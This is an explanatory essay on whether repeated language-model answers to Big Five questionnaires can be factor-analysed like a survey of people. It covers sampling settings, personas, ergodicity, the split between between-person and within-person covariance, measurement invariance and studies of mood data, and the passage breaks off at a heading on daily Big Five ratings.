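# Treating sampled language model outputs as respondents: within-person and between-person structure

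## Questionnaires, factor analysis and sampled answers

Psychologists describe personality with a few broad dimensions. They found these by giving long questionnaires to many people, measuring how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, and using factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations. The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness, which some questionnaires label intellect or imagination.

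Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models. Factor analysis needs many respondents, each supplying one row of answers, but a model is a single program. Researchers therefore produce the rows by asking one model repeatedly, telling it to answer as many different characters, or questioning many models.

Suppose a researcher has one model fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 400 times and stores the answers in a table with 400 rows and 50 columns. A survey of 400 people would give a table of the same shape, and statistical software will extract factors from either. Depending on how the researcher obtained the rows, the model's answers may be equivalent to those of 400 people or to those of one person who answered 400 times, and the factors mean different things in the two cases.

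### Items and their keys

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire items. Its 50-item Big Five form is a typical rating scale, with ten items for each dimension. Each item is a short phrase, such as "Am the life of the party", and the respondent rates how well it fits from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate").

An extravert should reject some of the extraversion phrases, such as "Don't talk a lot". Psychologists call these reverse-keyed items, and phrases like "Am the life of the party" forward-keyed items. To score a respondent's extraversion, they subtract each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and then add up the ten answers.

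The IPIP form mixes items from different dimensions and alternates the direction of keying so that people read each item. Respondents who see ten similar phrases in a row may tick the same box for all of them, which shrinks the variance of the scores and makes their relations with other variables look weaker than they are. Reverse keys also guard against response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. Somebody who ticks 4 for every item scores 4 on "Am the life of the party" and 2 on "Don't talk a lot", which average to the midpoint rather than a high extraversion score.

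A model gets the same kind of item in a text prompt. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces one prompt template, for a different Big Five questionnaire with 44 statements. The template introduces "a characteristic that may or may not apply to you", explains the numbers 1 to 5 and tells the model to reply with only one of those numbers. The IPIP form also instructs people to describe themselves in comparison with others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, but it is hard to see what a model would compare itself with.

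The IPIP also advises, based on experience with people, that the order of items and the number of response options matter little. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested a larger change on language models, comparing direct statements with scenario questions aimed at the same dimensions. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.067).

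### From correlations to factors

Four IPIP items are enough to show the arithmetic. Two belong to extraversion and two to emotional stability, and each pair has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item. The correlations below are invented. A correlation of 1 means that two columns of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. A correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation.

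| | Life of the party | Don't talk a lot | Relaxed most of the time | Get stressed out easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the party | 1 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't talk a lot | −0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxed most of the time | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.48 |
| Get stressed out easily | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 1 |

Factor analysis treats each answer, once standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder that belongs to that item alone:

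x_i = λ_i1 F_1 + λ_i2 F_2 + e_i

The weight λ is the loading, which measures how strongly one item is related to one factor. If the two factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and the remainders do not correlate with the factors or each other, then the correlation between items i and j is λ_i1 λ_j1 + λ_i2 λ_j2. The following loadings reproduce the whole table.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
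| Life of the party | 0.8 | 0 |
| Don't talk a lot | −0.7 | 0 |
| Relaxed most of the time | 0 | 0.6 |
| Get stressed out easily | 0 | −0.8 |

The first pair gives 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.56 and the second 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48. Pairing an item from the first pair with one from the second always gives 0. Squaring a loading gives the share of an item's variance that the factor explains, here 64% for "Am the life of the party". The reverse-keyed items get minus signs, although the calculation does not use the keying as input. The researcher reads the items and chooses the names "extraversion" and "emotional stability".

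Software has to work in the other direction, from correlations to loadings, and the toy example has too few items for that. Its single correlation, −0.56, determines only the product of the two loadings. A third extraversion item would give three correlations for three unknown loadings. With ten items, the correlations far outnumber the loadings, so the software looks for the loadings that best fit the correlations.

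The analyst still has to choose the number of factors and how to rotate them. *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise* (Strohacker, Keegan and colleagues, 2021) follows a common rule for the number, keeping a factor only if it accounts for more variance than its counterpart in random data. Rotating the two factors above by 45 degrees gives "Am the life of the party" a loading of 0.57 on both and "Get stressed out easily" loadings of 0.57 on one and −0.57 on the other, but leaves the correlations exactly the same. *Personality structure and measurement* (Revelle, 2009) recounts that Raymond Cattell, the psychologist who did most to bring factor analysis into personality research, saw this infinite number of equivalent solutions as the method's weak point. Most analysts choose the rotation in which each item loads strongly on one factor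 and close to zero on the others.

Response bias acts as an additional factor. If a tendency to agree with any statement loads 0.4 on each of the four items in the example, every correlation rises by 0.16. The −0.56 becomes −0.40, and "Am the life of the party" correlates 0.16 with "Am relaxed most of the time", though the two items share no trait. If all the items were forward-keyed, this tendency would look the same as a real trait in the correlation table.

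Factor loadings from model-generated answers look much like loadings from people. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) used generative agents, characters that a language model plays, as respondents to a long list of adjectives. In its five-factor solution, "ungregarious" (0.79) and "aloof" (0.76) load on a factor labelled Introversion, while "forceful" (0.69) and "unbold" (−0.77) load in opposite directions on a factor labelled Assertiveness.

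A sensible-looking factor solution does not establish that the factors cause the correlations, as Cattell believed, because similarities in the items' meaning can produce a factor pattern without any respondents. *semanticfa* (2026) presents a software package that factor-analyses questionnaires from the wording of the items alone. For the 50 IPIP items, the package gave three factors that corresponded mainly to neuroticism, conscientiousness and openness, with the extraversion and agreeableness items mostly blended or scattered. The similarities it computed between items correlated 0.46 with the correlations between those items in the answers of 874,434 people. Language models learn from text, so a partly Big Five-like result from 400 rows of model answers is weak evidence that the rows came from anything resembling 400 different individuals.

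### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. For an item rated from 1 to 5, those digits normally get nearly all the probability. If the model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.60 for "Am relaxed most of the time", about 240 of 400 sampled answers will be 4. For some models, the service described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* can return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens, so a researcher can sometimes read the distribution directly instead of drawing 400 samples.

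Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If p_k is the probability of option k at temperature 1, then at temperature T it becomes p_k^(1/T), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all options. With invented starting values:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard deviation of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
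| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.10 |

In a survey of people, the spread of answers in a column depends on the people surveyed. With sampled model outputs, the researcher can nearly triple that spread by changing the sampling temperature. Near temperature 0, the model gives the same answer in almost every row, and a column without variance cannot correlate with any other column.

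The random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same answer again, but the seed does not give row 17 traits of its own. Seeds are also not fully reliable. Cohere, a model provider, still documents a seed that reproduces the same tokens, but warns that model updates may break this. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and does not guarantee identical results. A contributor to the thread *Question about the Use of Seed Parameter and Deterministic Outputs* on the company's developer forum explained that OpenAI's models did not compute identical token scores from one run to the next.

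Users can't adjust these settings on several of the strongest current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many providers, OpenAI rejects a temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 also decides when and how much to reason before it replies. When it does reason, two rows can differ because the model sampled different reasoning, not only because it sampled a different answer at the end.

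How the researcher sends the items matters at least as much. A call is one request to a model, which the model answers without memory of any other request. A session is a conversation in which earlier questions and answers stay visible to the model because the developer's software resends them at each turn. OpenAI describes the messages in a request as "the conversation so far".

Suppose the researcher puts every item in its own call, making 20,000 calls for the 400 rows. The 50 answers in a row then share only a row number, which the researcher's script assigned. Shuffling a column would lose no information, and the expected correlation between any two items is zero. If the model instead answers all 50 items in one session, its earlier answers are in the context when it generates later ones. After a 5 for "Am the life of the party", a low number for "Don't talk a lot" becomes more likely,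 so the items correlate across rows. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examined both within-session and between-session designs, and created variation with a grid of parameter settings and with personas.

A persona is a description of a character that the researcher tells the model to answer as, such as a shy accountant of sixty. Adding a persona changes the model's input and therefore the probabilities of its answers. Four hundred personas give 400 different sets of probabilities, so the differences between rows would largely reappear if the researcher sampled the answers again. If all 400 rows come from one fixed configuration (the combination of model, prompt, persona and sampling settings), they differ by chance.

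### Persons, items and occasions

These cases fit in what psychologists now call the data box, which Cattell proposed in 1946, with persons along one edge, items along another and occasions along the third. Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022), in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science*, build it up from an ordinary survey, which is a flat table of persons by items. Repeating the survey on later occasions and stacking the tables produces the box. Slicing the box by person then gives a table of occasions by items for each person.

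Both kinds of slice have items as columns, so the same factor analysis can be run on either. R-technique correlates items over persons on one occasion and yields between-person structure, the dimensions along which people differ. P-technique correlates items over the occasions of one person and yields within-person structure, which describes what rises and falls together in that person's life. These structures can differ, since a person may be most sociable on evenings when they are relaxed even if relaxed people in general are no more sociable than tense ones.

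Strohacker and colleagues ran between-person and within-person factor analyses on the same 12 items about readiness to exercise, such as "energetic", "drained" and "achy". A single survey of 572 people gave four factors. Another 29 people then answered by phone up to four times a day for two weeks, 42 to 56 times each. Only two of them showed four factors, and most showed two or three. Around 50 answers per person is few for 12 items, so some of the variation between people is probably noise, though simulations that the study cites recovered similar loading patterns from 50 and from 300 observations.

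The 400 model rows can go into either slice. Repeated calls with one prompt resemble 400 occasions of one respondent, so the analysis is P-technique. Single answers from 400 personas resemble R-technique data, provided one accepts a persona as a respondent, which researchers dispute. A study can also fill the whole box. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* had repeated runs from each of its 25 models. It repeated its factor analysis on the 25 model averages, which removes the differences between runs of the same model, and found the same five factors.

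Psychology has an older pair of terms for the two aims. The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined them in 1894 to distinguish nomothetic sciences, which look for general laws, from idiographic sciences, which try to understand the particular case. Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, popularised the terms in English from 1937 on, and mostly used "nomothetic" for research on populations and "idiographic" for research on the single person. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues trace a lasting confusion to this shift in *Beyond Nomothetics and Idiographics*. In Windelband's sense, a law that holds for every person is nomothetic, and so is a pattern that holds only for a population as a whole, but the population pattern need not describe anyone in it.

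A factor that separates 400 personas describes differences between them. Treating it as a trait that operates inside one persona, or inside the model, assumes an ergodic process, in which statistics across individuals equal statistics over time for any single individual. Phan and colleagues write that psychological phenomena virtually never meet the conditions for ergodicity.

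## When a group's structure describes an individual

Peter Molenaar, a methodologist at Pennsylvania State University, brought the idea of an ergodic process from thermodynamics into psychology in 2004. The particles of a gas are interchangeable apart from their position and momentum, so a physicist can learn about one particle from the whole gas. Molenaar objected that psychologists treat people the same way without checking whether this is justified.

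Molenaar and Ram (2009), in *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes*, describe how researchers pool the answers of a sample as if the people in it were replications of one another, and how psychologists then use the resulting factors to assess, advise and treat individuals. Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that this use of the factors is valid only in the rare cases where the process under study meets strict conditions, which they take from the ergodic theorems in mathematics.

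### The two conditions

In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff published the theorem that Molenaar relies on. It gives the conditions under which the average of a quantity over a whole population at one moment equals its long-run average for almost every member. The quantity can be a score or the product of two scores, so the theorem applies to means and also to the variances and covariances that factor analysis uses.

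For processes with normally distributed scores, Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, names stationarity and homogeneity as the conditions under which a group's structure describes an individual. Stationarity requires each person's mean and variance to stay constant over time, without trends or cycles, and the relation between their scores on two occasions to depend only on how far apart the occasions are. Homogeneity requires everybody to follow the same statistical model with the same parameter values. In factor analysis, this means the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations between factors. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explicitly add that everybody must have the same mean.

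Traits cannot meet the requirement of equal means. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrate this with intelligence tests. If 20% of people have an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require every person to score above 115 on 20% of occasions. They conclude that a process cannot be ergodic wherever people differ in a stable way. Personality questionnaires are designed to measure such stable differences.

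Stationarity depends more on how long the researcher observes the process. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of frustration while learning calculus, which probably falls as the learner improves. Hardly any psychological process is stationary over a whole life, but some are roughly stationary over a few weeks. Measuring more often within those weeks can still reveal changes that a coarser schedule would miss.

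### Splitting the covariance

A short derivation shows what the conditions do. Suppose that many people each take the same two measurements, x and y, on many occasions, and that every person's scores fluctuate around a constant personal mean. Any score's distance from the grand mean then has two parts:

score − grand mean = (personal mean − grand mean) + (score − personal mean)

To get the covariance of x and y over all people and occasions, write both distances this way, multiply them and average the result. The multiplication gives four products. Two of them mix a personal-mean part with a fluctuation part, and these average to zero, because a person's mean is a constant for that person and the fluctuations around it cancel out. Two products remain:

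total covariance = covariance of the personal means + average covariance within persons

The same holds for variances and for the full covariance matrix of a set of items: Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within, where Σ_within is the average of the individual persons' covariance matrices. A survey that questions each person once, at an arbitrary moment, estimates Σ_total, so its results mix the between-person and within-person structures in proportions that depend on how much people differ from each other and how much each person fluctuates.

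The intraclass correlation measures that proportion for a single variable:

ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The ICC is 1 when each person's score never changes, and 0 when everyone has the same mean and only fluctuates around it. It is called a correlation because it equals the correlation between two scores from the same person, provided the fluctuations on the two occasions are independent. A table with one row per respondent is not enough to calculate an ICC, because it doesn't separate between-person variance from within-person variance.

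Dividing the covariance split by the standard deviations turns it into a formula for correlations:

r_total = √(ICC_x × ICC_y) × r_between + √((1 − ICC_x) × (1 − ICC_y)) × r_within

Here r_within is computed from the average within-person covariance and variances. The survey correlation is close to r_between if both variables are very stable within each person, and close to r_within if both fluctuate a lot around personal means that are similar across people.

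### Typing speed and errors

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* uses a standard example in which the between-person and within-person relationships have opposite signs. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both faster and more accurate. But anyone who forces themselves to type faster than usual makes more errors.

The table illustrates the mixture with invented numbers. Speed is in words per minute, and errors are per page. Every typist's speed and errors vary in the same way around that typist's own means. The last column gives the difference in errors associated with typing 10 words per minute faster, which is 10 times the covariance of speed and errors divided by the variance of speed.

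| | Variance of speed | Variance of errors | Covariance | Correlation | Errors per 10 extra words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists' personal means | 100 | 4 | −16 | −0.80 | −1.6 |
| Occasions of one typist | 25 | 1 | +4 | +0.80 | +1.6 |
| One-time survey | 125 | 5 | −12 | −0.48 | −1.0 |

The survey row is the sum of the two rows above it, except in the last two columns. Its correlation is −12 / √(125 × 5) = −12/25 = −0.48. Both variables have an ICC of 0.80, so the formula for correlations also gives 0.8 × (−0.80) + 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.48.

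The correlation between speed and errors is +0.80 within each typist and −0.80 between typists' usual performances, so the survey's correlation of −0.48 describes neither. A manager who read the survey as advice would expect a typist who speeds up by 10 words a minute to make one fewer error per page, but that typist will make 1.6 more.

The survey result also depends on whom the researcher recruits. Suppose the next sample comes from a typing pool whose members are closer in skill, so that their personal means have variances of 25 and 1 and a covariance of −4. The within-person covariance is still 4, so the total covariance is now −4 + 4 = 0, and speed and errors appear unrelated. If all the typists had exactly the same skill, the between-person covariance would be zero and the survey would give a correlation of +0.80. This last group is the only one that meets the homogeneity condition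 and whose survey describes its members.

Equal means are not enough for a group's structure to describe an individual if people fluctuate in different ways. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a case, based on a study of schoolchildren, in which some children tried harder after they had felt in control of a task and others relaxed. Suppose that all the typists have the same mean speed and error rate, but that the within-person covariance between speed and errors is +4 for half of them and −4 for the other half, perhaps because typists in the second half make errors when they hesitate. The average within-person covariance and the survey correlation are then both 0, although every typist has a correlation of +0.80 or −0.80.

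Non-stationarity has a similar effect even when everybody is alike. Suppose identical beginners take the same typing course, and each one's average speed climbs steadily by about 35 words a minute while average errors fall steadily by about 7 a page. These trends have variances of 100 and 4 over time and a covariance of −20. The daily fluctuations are as before. A survey on any one day compares people at the same stage of the course, so it gives a correlation between speed and errors of +0.80. An analysis of one student over the whole course gives (−20 + 4) / √(125 × 5) = −0.64. The group correlation reflects the student's fluctuations around the learning curve but not the learning itself.

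Molenaar concludes that if either condition fails, no lawful relation links the between-person results of R-technique to the within-person results of P-technique. His chapter with Ram makes a weaker claim, that no a priori relationship exists, and the typing example supports only that one. The three covariance matrices have a fixed relation, since one is the sum of the other two, but a survey shows only the sum. Its covariance of −12 could come from a between-person covariance of −16 and a within-person covariance of +4, or from −12 between people and no within-person relation.

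Surveys can still help us learn about individuals. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena* notes that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing people, not from experiments or from following individuals over time. The article recommends a less direct approach, which is to write a theory as a formal model, simulate it, and check both the between-person and within-person patterns it produces. For example, a theory in which typists differ in a fixed skill and each trades accuracy for speed predicts a correlation between speed and errors of −0.80 between people and +0.80 within them. Survey results can rule out theories that predict the wrong between-person pattern, but they cannot identify the correct theory.

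### What a between-person factor means for one person

Factors are derived from correlations, so they have the same problem. Denny Borsboom, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, has devoted much of his work to what a factor found in a population can mean for an individual in it.

A factor score is a position relative to other people. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) gives the example of John, who has a score of 1 on general intelligence, the factor that explains why scores on different mental tests correlate. If the researcher scales the factor to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, John's score means only that 84% of the population have lower scores. Unlike the number of test questions he answered correctly, his factor score depends on how other people did, and if everybody else died, the statement that John has a score of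 1 would no longer refer to anything.

Consider next what happens when a trait never changes. In the simplest model, person i's answer to item j on occasion t is

x_ijt = λ_j θ_i + e_ijt

where θ_i is the person's trait level, λ_j is the item's loading, and e_ijt is a random error that is independent across items and occasions. Across people, θ varies, so the covariance between items j and k is λ_j λ_k times the variance of θ. For the two extraversion items from the previous section, with loadings of 0.8 and −0.7, this gives the correlation of −0.56. Now give the same two items to one person every day for a year. That person's θ is the same every day, so only the errors vary, and they are independent. The expected correlation is 0.

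A factor can fully explain the correlations between items across people without explaining any of the variation within a person. It accounts for why John's answers differ from Jane's, but not for why John's answers change from Monday to Tuesday. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues point out that psychologists usually think of intelligence this way, as a stable level plus measurement error. On that assumption, an analysis of one person over time would yield no factor. They contrast this with claims, based on differences between people, that general intelligence is a mechanism in the mind or that extraversion causes individuals to go to parties.

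Even if a trait varies within people, a between-person analysis does not show how. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues report a simulation by Molenaar, Hilde Huizenga and John Nesselroade in which every simulated person had a different factor structure, with up to four factors and individual loadings. Yet a single factor was enough to fit the differences between these people at one time. Most of them did not have a one-factor structure, and the loadings did not match even for those who did. In another simulation, Molenaar compared the factor scores that the between-person model gave each person with scores from that person's own series. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

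Inferring the group's structure from that of individuals fails too. Everyone can have the same one-factor structure over time while the differences between people have any structure, because personal means can follow a separate pattern. The covariance split doesn't constrain how Σ_between relates to Σ_within.

Yet something in John must make him different from Jane. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues agree, and compare the case to cars, bicycles and horse-drawn carriages racing on several tracks. A vehicle that does well on one track will tend to do well on the others, so the times correlate and a single factor, racing ability, can explain the correlations. The factor is real in the sense that a Ferrari has more of it than a carriage. But an engineer who took the vehicles apart would find no common component that is racing ability, because engines, legs and pedals produce it in different ways.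 Two people might likewise reach the same level of intelligence by different routes. The between-person model requires only that the differences between people affect the test items in the right pattern, whatever produces those differences.

In a 2015 article, Borsboom answers a philosophical objection to this view. Weinberger had argued that a factor cannot cause differences in test scores across a population unless it also causes scores in at least some individuals. If so, anyone who thinks differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores must accept that changing John's intelligence would change his IQ score.

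Borsboom replied that there are two ways to change John's factor score from 1 to 0. One is to lower John's intelligence. The other is to raise everyone else's until the population mean equals his. Either way, his expected test result also falls to 0, as long as the researcher expresses test results relative to the population too. The factor model does not distinguish between the two interventions. He compared this to a cycling race, in which the winner could have come second by riding more slowly or because somebody else rode faster.

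The reply is logically sound, but Borsboom finds the purely between-person reading unsatisfying and writes that it cannot support much of what psychologists do. Looking for genes for intelligence, or asking what antidepressants do to depression, hardly makes sense if the factor refers only to positions in a population. He argues that researchers who want the within-person reading have to assume it or test it, because the factor model does not imply it.

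### Measurement invariance across persons and occasions

Researchers often need less than full ergodicity. They may accept that people have different means and fluctuate differently, and want to know only whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in one person over time as it does across people. In their version of the question, in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, Borsboom and Dolan (2007) ask when a researcher can attribute two differences in scores to the same underlying attribute. In their example, Hank's score rises by 10 points between two occasions, and on another day he scores 10 points more than Jane.

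Their answer is measurement invariance. A questionnaire item is invariant with respect to some grouping if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they are in:

f(Y | X = x) = f(Y | X = x, S = s)

Here Y is the answer, X the trait, S the group, and f the probability distribution of the answers. If women and men who are equally emotionally stable tend to give different answers to "Get stressed out easily", the item is not invariant across sex. Psychologists usually apply the definition to groups like these, but S can also stand for a single person or occasion.

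In the linear factor model, invariance across both persons and occasions comes down to one equation for everybody at all times:

y_it = τ + Λ η_it + ε_it

The vector y_it holds person i's answers on occasion t, and η_it holds that person's factor levels at that time. Λ is the loading matrix. The intercepts τ are the expected answers when all factors are zero, and the residuals ε have a covariance matrix Θ, which contains the error variances. Invariance requires τ, Λ and Θ to be the same for every person and occasion. It does not restrict η, so people can differ in their average factor levels, in how much these fluctuate and in how the factors correlate. The levels can also drift indefinitely, so stationarity is not necessary.

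The split from earlier in this section shows why this is useful. For simplicity, we again assume that everyone's factor levels are stationary. Person i's average answers are then τ plus Λ times that person's average factor levels. Φ_between is the covariance matrix of the average factor levels across people, Φ_i is the covariance matrix of the factors over person i's occasions, and Φ_within is the average of all the Φ_i. Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged.

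| Data | Covariance matrix of the items |
|---|---|
| Personal means | Λ Φ_between Λ′ |
| Occasions of person i | Λ Φ_i Λ′ + Θ |
| One-time survey | Λ (Φ_between + Φ_within) Λ′ + Θ |

All three contain the same loadings Λ but differ in the factor covariances. Suppose the researcher had measured typing with three speed tests and three accuracy tests, all invariant. Each analysis would sort the tests into the same two factors with the same loadings, but the correlation between the speed and error factors would be −0.80 across personal means, +0.80 within a typist and −0.48 in the survey. The tests measure the same two attributes at both levels, but the attributes are related differently at each level.

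The loadings agree only in the items' original units. Much factor analysis starts from correlations, which rescale every item to variance 1, so the loadings no longer match. For example, a speed test with a loading of 1 and an error variance of 25 has a standardised loading of √(25/50) = 0.71 within a typist, √(125/150) = 0.91 in the survey, and 1 across exact personal means, where the errors have averaged out. A researcher who compared these numbers would wrongly conclude that the test worked differently at each level.

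Equal intercepts matter as much as equal loadings. Suppose one person reads "Am the life of the party" as a remark about drinking and always rates it a point lower than equally extraverted people do. This person's answers still rise and fall with extraversion over time, so the loading is unaffected. But if many people have such habits with many items, the differences in intercepts add covariances between items to the between-person data, and these can form any pattern. Everyone can therefore share one structure over time that the between-person data do not show.

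Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues describe which group-level findings a researcher can apply to an individual under each combination of conditions. They call it local homogeneity when the same measurement structure holds over time within every person.

| What holds | What carries over from group to individual |
|---|---|
| Ergodicity | Everything, including means, variances and correlations between factors |
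| Measurement invariance and local homogeneity, but not ergodicity | The number of factors and the loadings, but not the factors' means, variances or correlations |
| Local homogeneity only | Ordinarily neither the number of factors nor the loadings, except by accident |
| None of them | Nothing, even in principle |

They offered part of this as a conjecture, but in the linear model the agreement of the loadings follows from the covariance matrices above. The number of factors can differ, because a trait that never changes within a person has zero variance in Φ_i and drops out of that person's covariance matrix. Measurement invariance can therefore hold perfectly for a questionnaire even if none of its five factors appear in any individual's repeated answers. It guarantees that a trait which does vary within a person affects the items in the same way as it does between people, but it doesn't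 guarantee that the trait varies within a person.

A researcher testing invariance has to keep each person's mean. Many analyses of repeated measurements first subtract it. This removes the differences between Hank and Jane, which have to lie on the same dimension as the changes in Hank for invariance to hold. Borsboom and Dolan raised this objection to a proposal by Nesselroade and three colleagues, which allowed the loadings to differ from person to person and required only that the factors correlate in the same way within everybody. They also objected that equal correlations don't show equal meaning. Adults lose a little height as they age, so height and weight correlate negatively over time in people who gain weight and positively in people who lose it, even though a tape measure measures height in both groups.

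Molenaar thinks that equal loadings are too strict a test for data over time. He gives the example of several radar stations tracking several aircraft, where one can treat each aircraft as a factor and the strength of its signal at each station as a loading. The loadings change constantly as the aircraft move, but the aircraft stay the same, so changing loadings do not prove a change in meaning. In this example, though, the geometry of stations and aircraft explains how the loadings should change. Questionnaire researchers rarely have a comparable theory of why an item's loading should move, and without one, unequal loadings leave it unclear whether two people's factors are the same.

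## What studies of people found at each level

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone how far within-person and between-person structure differ in practice. They need to measure many people on many occasions each, and few have done so.

### Nine correlations in six samples

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reused data from six earlier studies. In five of them, people rated their moods or symptoms one to ten times a day for six to 100 days. In the sixth, researchers recorded heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia (the speeding and slowing of the heart with each breath) in a sleep laboratory. Many participants were patients with anxiety, depression or personality disorders.

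Fisher and colleagues treated each data set as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. They correlated two variables down each column, over one person's occasions, and along each row, across people on one occasion, as in a one-time survey. Sample 1, for example, yielded 78 correlations of each kind. The table shows the mean correlation of each kind, with the standard deviation in brackets. The table's last column gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce between surveys of the same number of people, approximately (1 − r²)/√(n − 1).

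| Sample | Variables | Within individuals | One-time surveys | Chance spread of surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depressed mood, loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.05 |
| 1 | Depressed mood, worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.06 |
| 1 | Fear, avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.09 |
| 2 | Heart rate, sinus arrhythmia | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) | 0.10 |
| 3 | Positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.11 |
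| 4 | Positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) | 0.12 |
| 5 | Positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) | 0.09 |
| 6 | Positive and negative mood, low arousal | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) | 0.07 |
| 6 | Positive and negative mood, high arousal | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) | 0.11 |

The means agreed fairly well in four of the nine comparisons, all of them between positive and negative mood. The means for the heart measurements also seemed to agree until Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one measurement to the next, after which the within-person correlation fell to −0.18.

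In sample 1, symptoms correlated much more strongly in the survey than they did within people on average. Since a survey mixes differences between people with changes within them, participants' averages for depressed mood and loss of pleasure must correlate even more strongly than 0.75. People prone to one symptom are very often prone to the other, but the two less reliably worsen on the same day.

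Correlations between symptoms also differed greatly from person to person. Depressed mood and worry correlated at −0.11 in one participant and 0.89 in another. For some people, fear and avoidance were unrelated. Fisher and colleagues point out that the standard treatment for phobias, which gets patients to stop avoiding what they fear, assumes that the two are related.

The article's best-known result is that variance was up to four times larger among individuals than in groups. The ratio actually compares standard deviations, 0.28 against 0.07 in sample 4, and the 0.07 measures only how much the correlation varied from one survey of the same people to the next. In six of the nine rows, that variation is no larger than chance would produce. With ten times as many participants, chance variation would shrink to about a third, and the ratio would rise from four to about twelve without any change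 in the individuals.

Hamaker and Ryan wrote to the journal about the article. In *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia refer to "within-sample temporal instability" in the survey estimates. Some of the movement may be real change over time, because the same people appear in every survey and the formula therefore slightly overstates how much the estimates would move by chance. The ratio is still a poor measure of how much people differ.

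Chance explains little of the spread in correlations among individuals. Participants in sample 1 answered 130 times on average. If they all had a true correlation of 0.47, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Subtracting that chance variance from the observed variance lowers the standard deviation only from 0.23 to 0.22.

### Generalising without ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) disagreed in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They argued that ergodicity guarantees that all group findings generalise, but that some can generalise without it, as factor loadings do under measurement invariance. They see a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes, and use "conditional equivalence" for cases where group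 and individual results agree after the researcher has controlled for the ways in which people differ or change.

The typists from the previous section are such a case, because the levels agree once skill is held constant. Adolf and Fried add that a study's design can partly control for differences between people. In a drug trial, random assignment balances out unmeasured differences between patients. The trial then estimates the drug's effect within the average person, provided the effect is stable over time.

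The average person may not resemble any patient, though. If a drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the trial will find no average effect. Each further control also narrows the group to which the result applies, and a researcher who has to control for everything that makes one person distinctive has studied only that person. Adolf and Fried accept that whether the conditional result is still worth having depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

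Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher used the letter's term in the subtitle of their *Reply to Adolf and Fried*, "Conditional equivalence and imperatives for person-level science". The two sides held similar views. The 2018 article already described a continuum and recommended sorting people into groups if their variation differs in kind, which is a way of conditioning. It also advised anyone running a one-time survey to collect repeated measurements from a subsample. Adolf and Fried's correction means that a failed test of ergodicity does not rule out that a particular correlation carries over from the group to individuals.

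### Daily ratings of the Big Five

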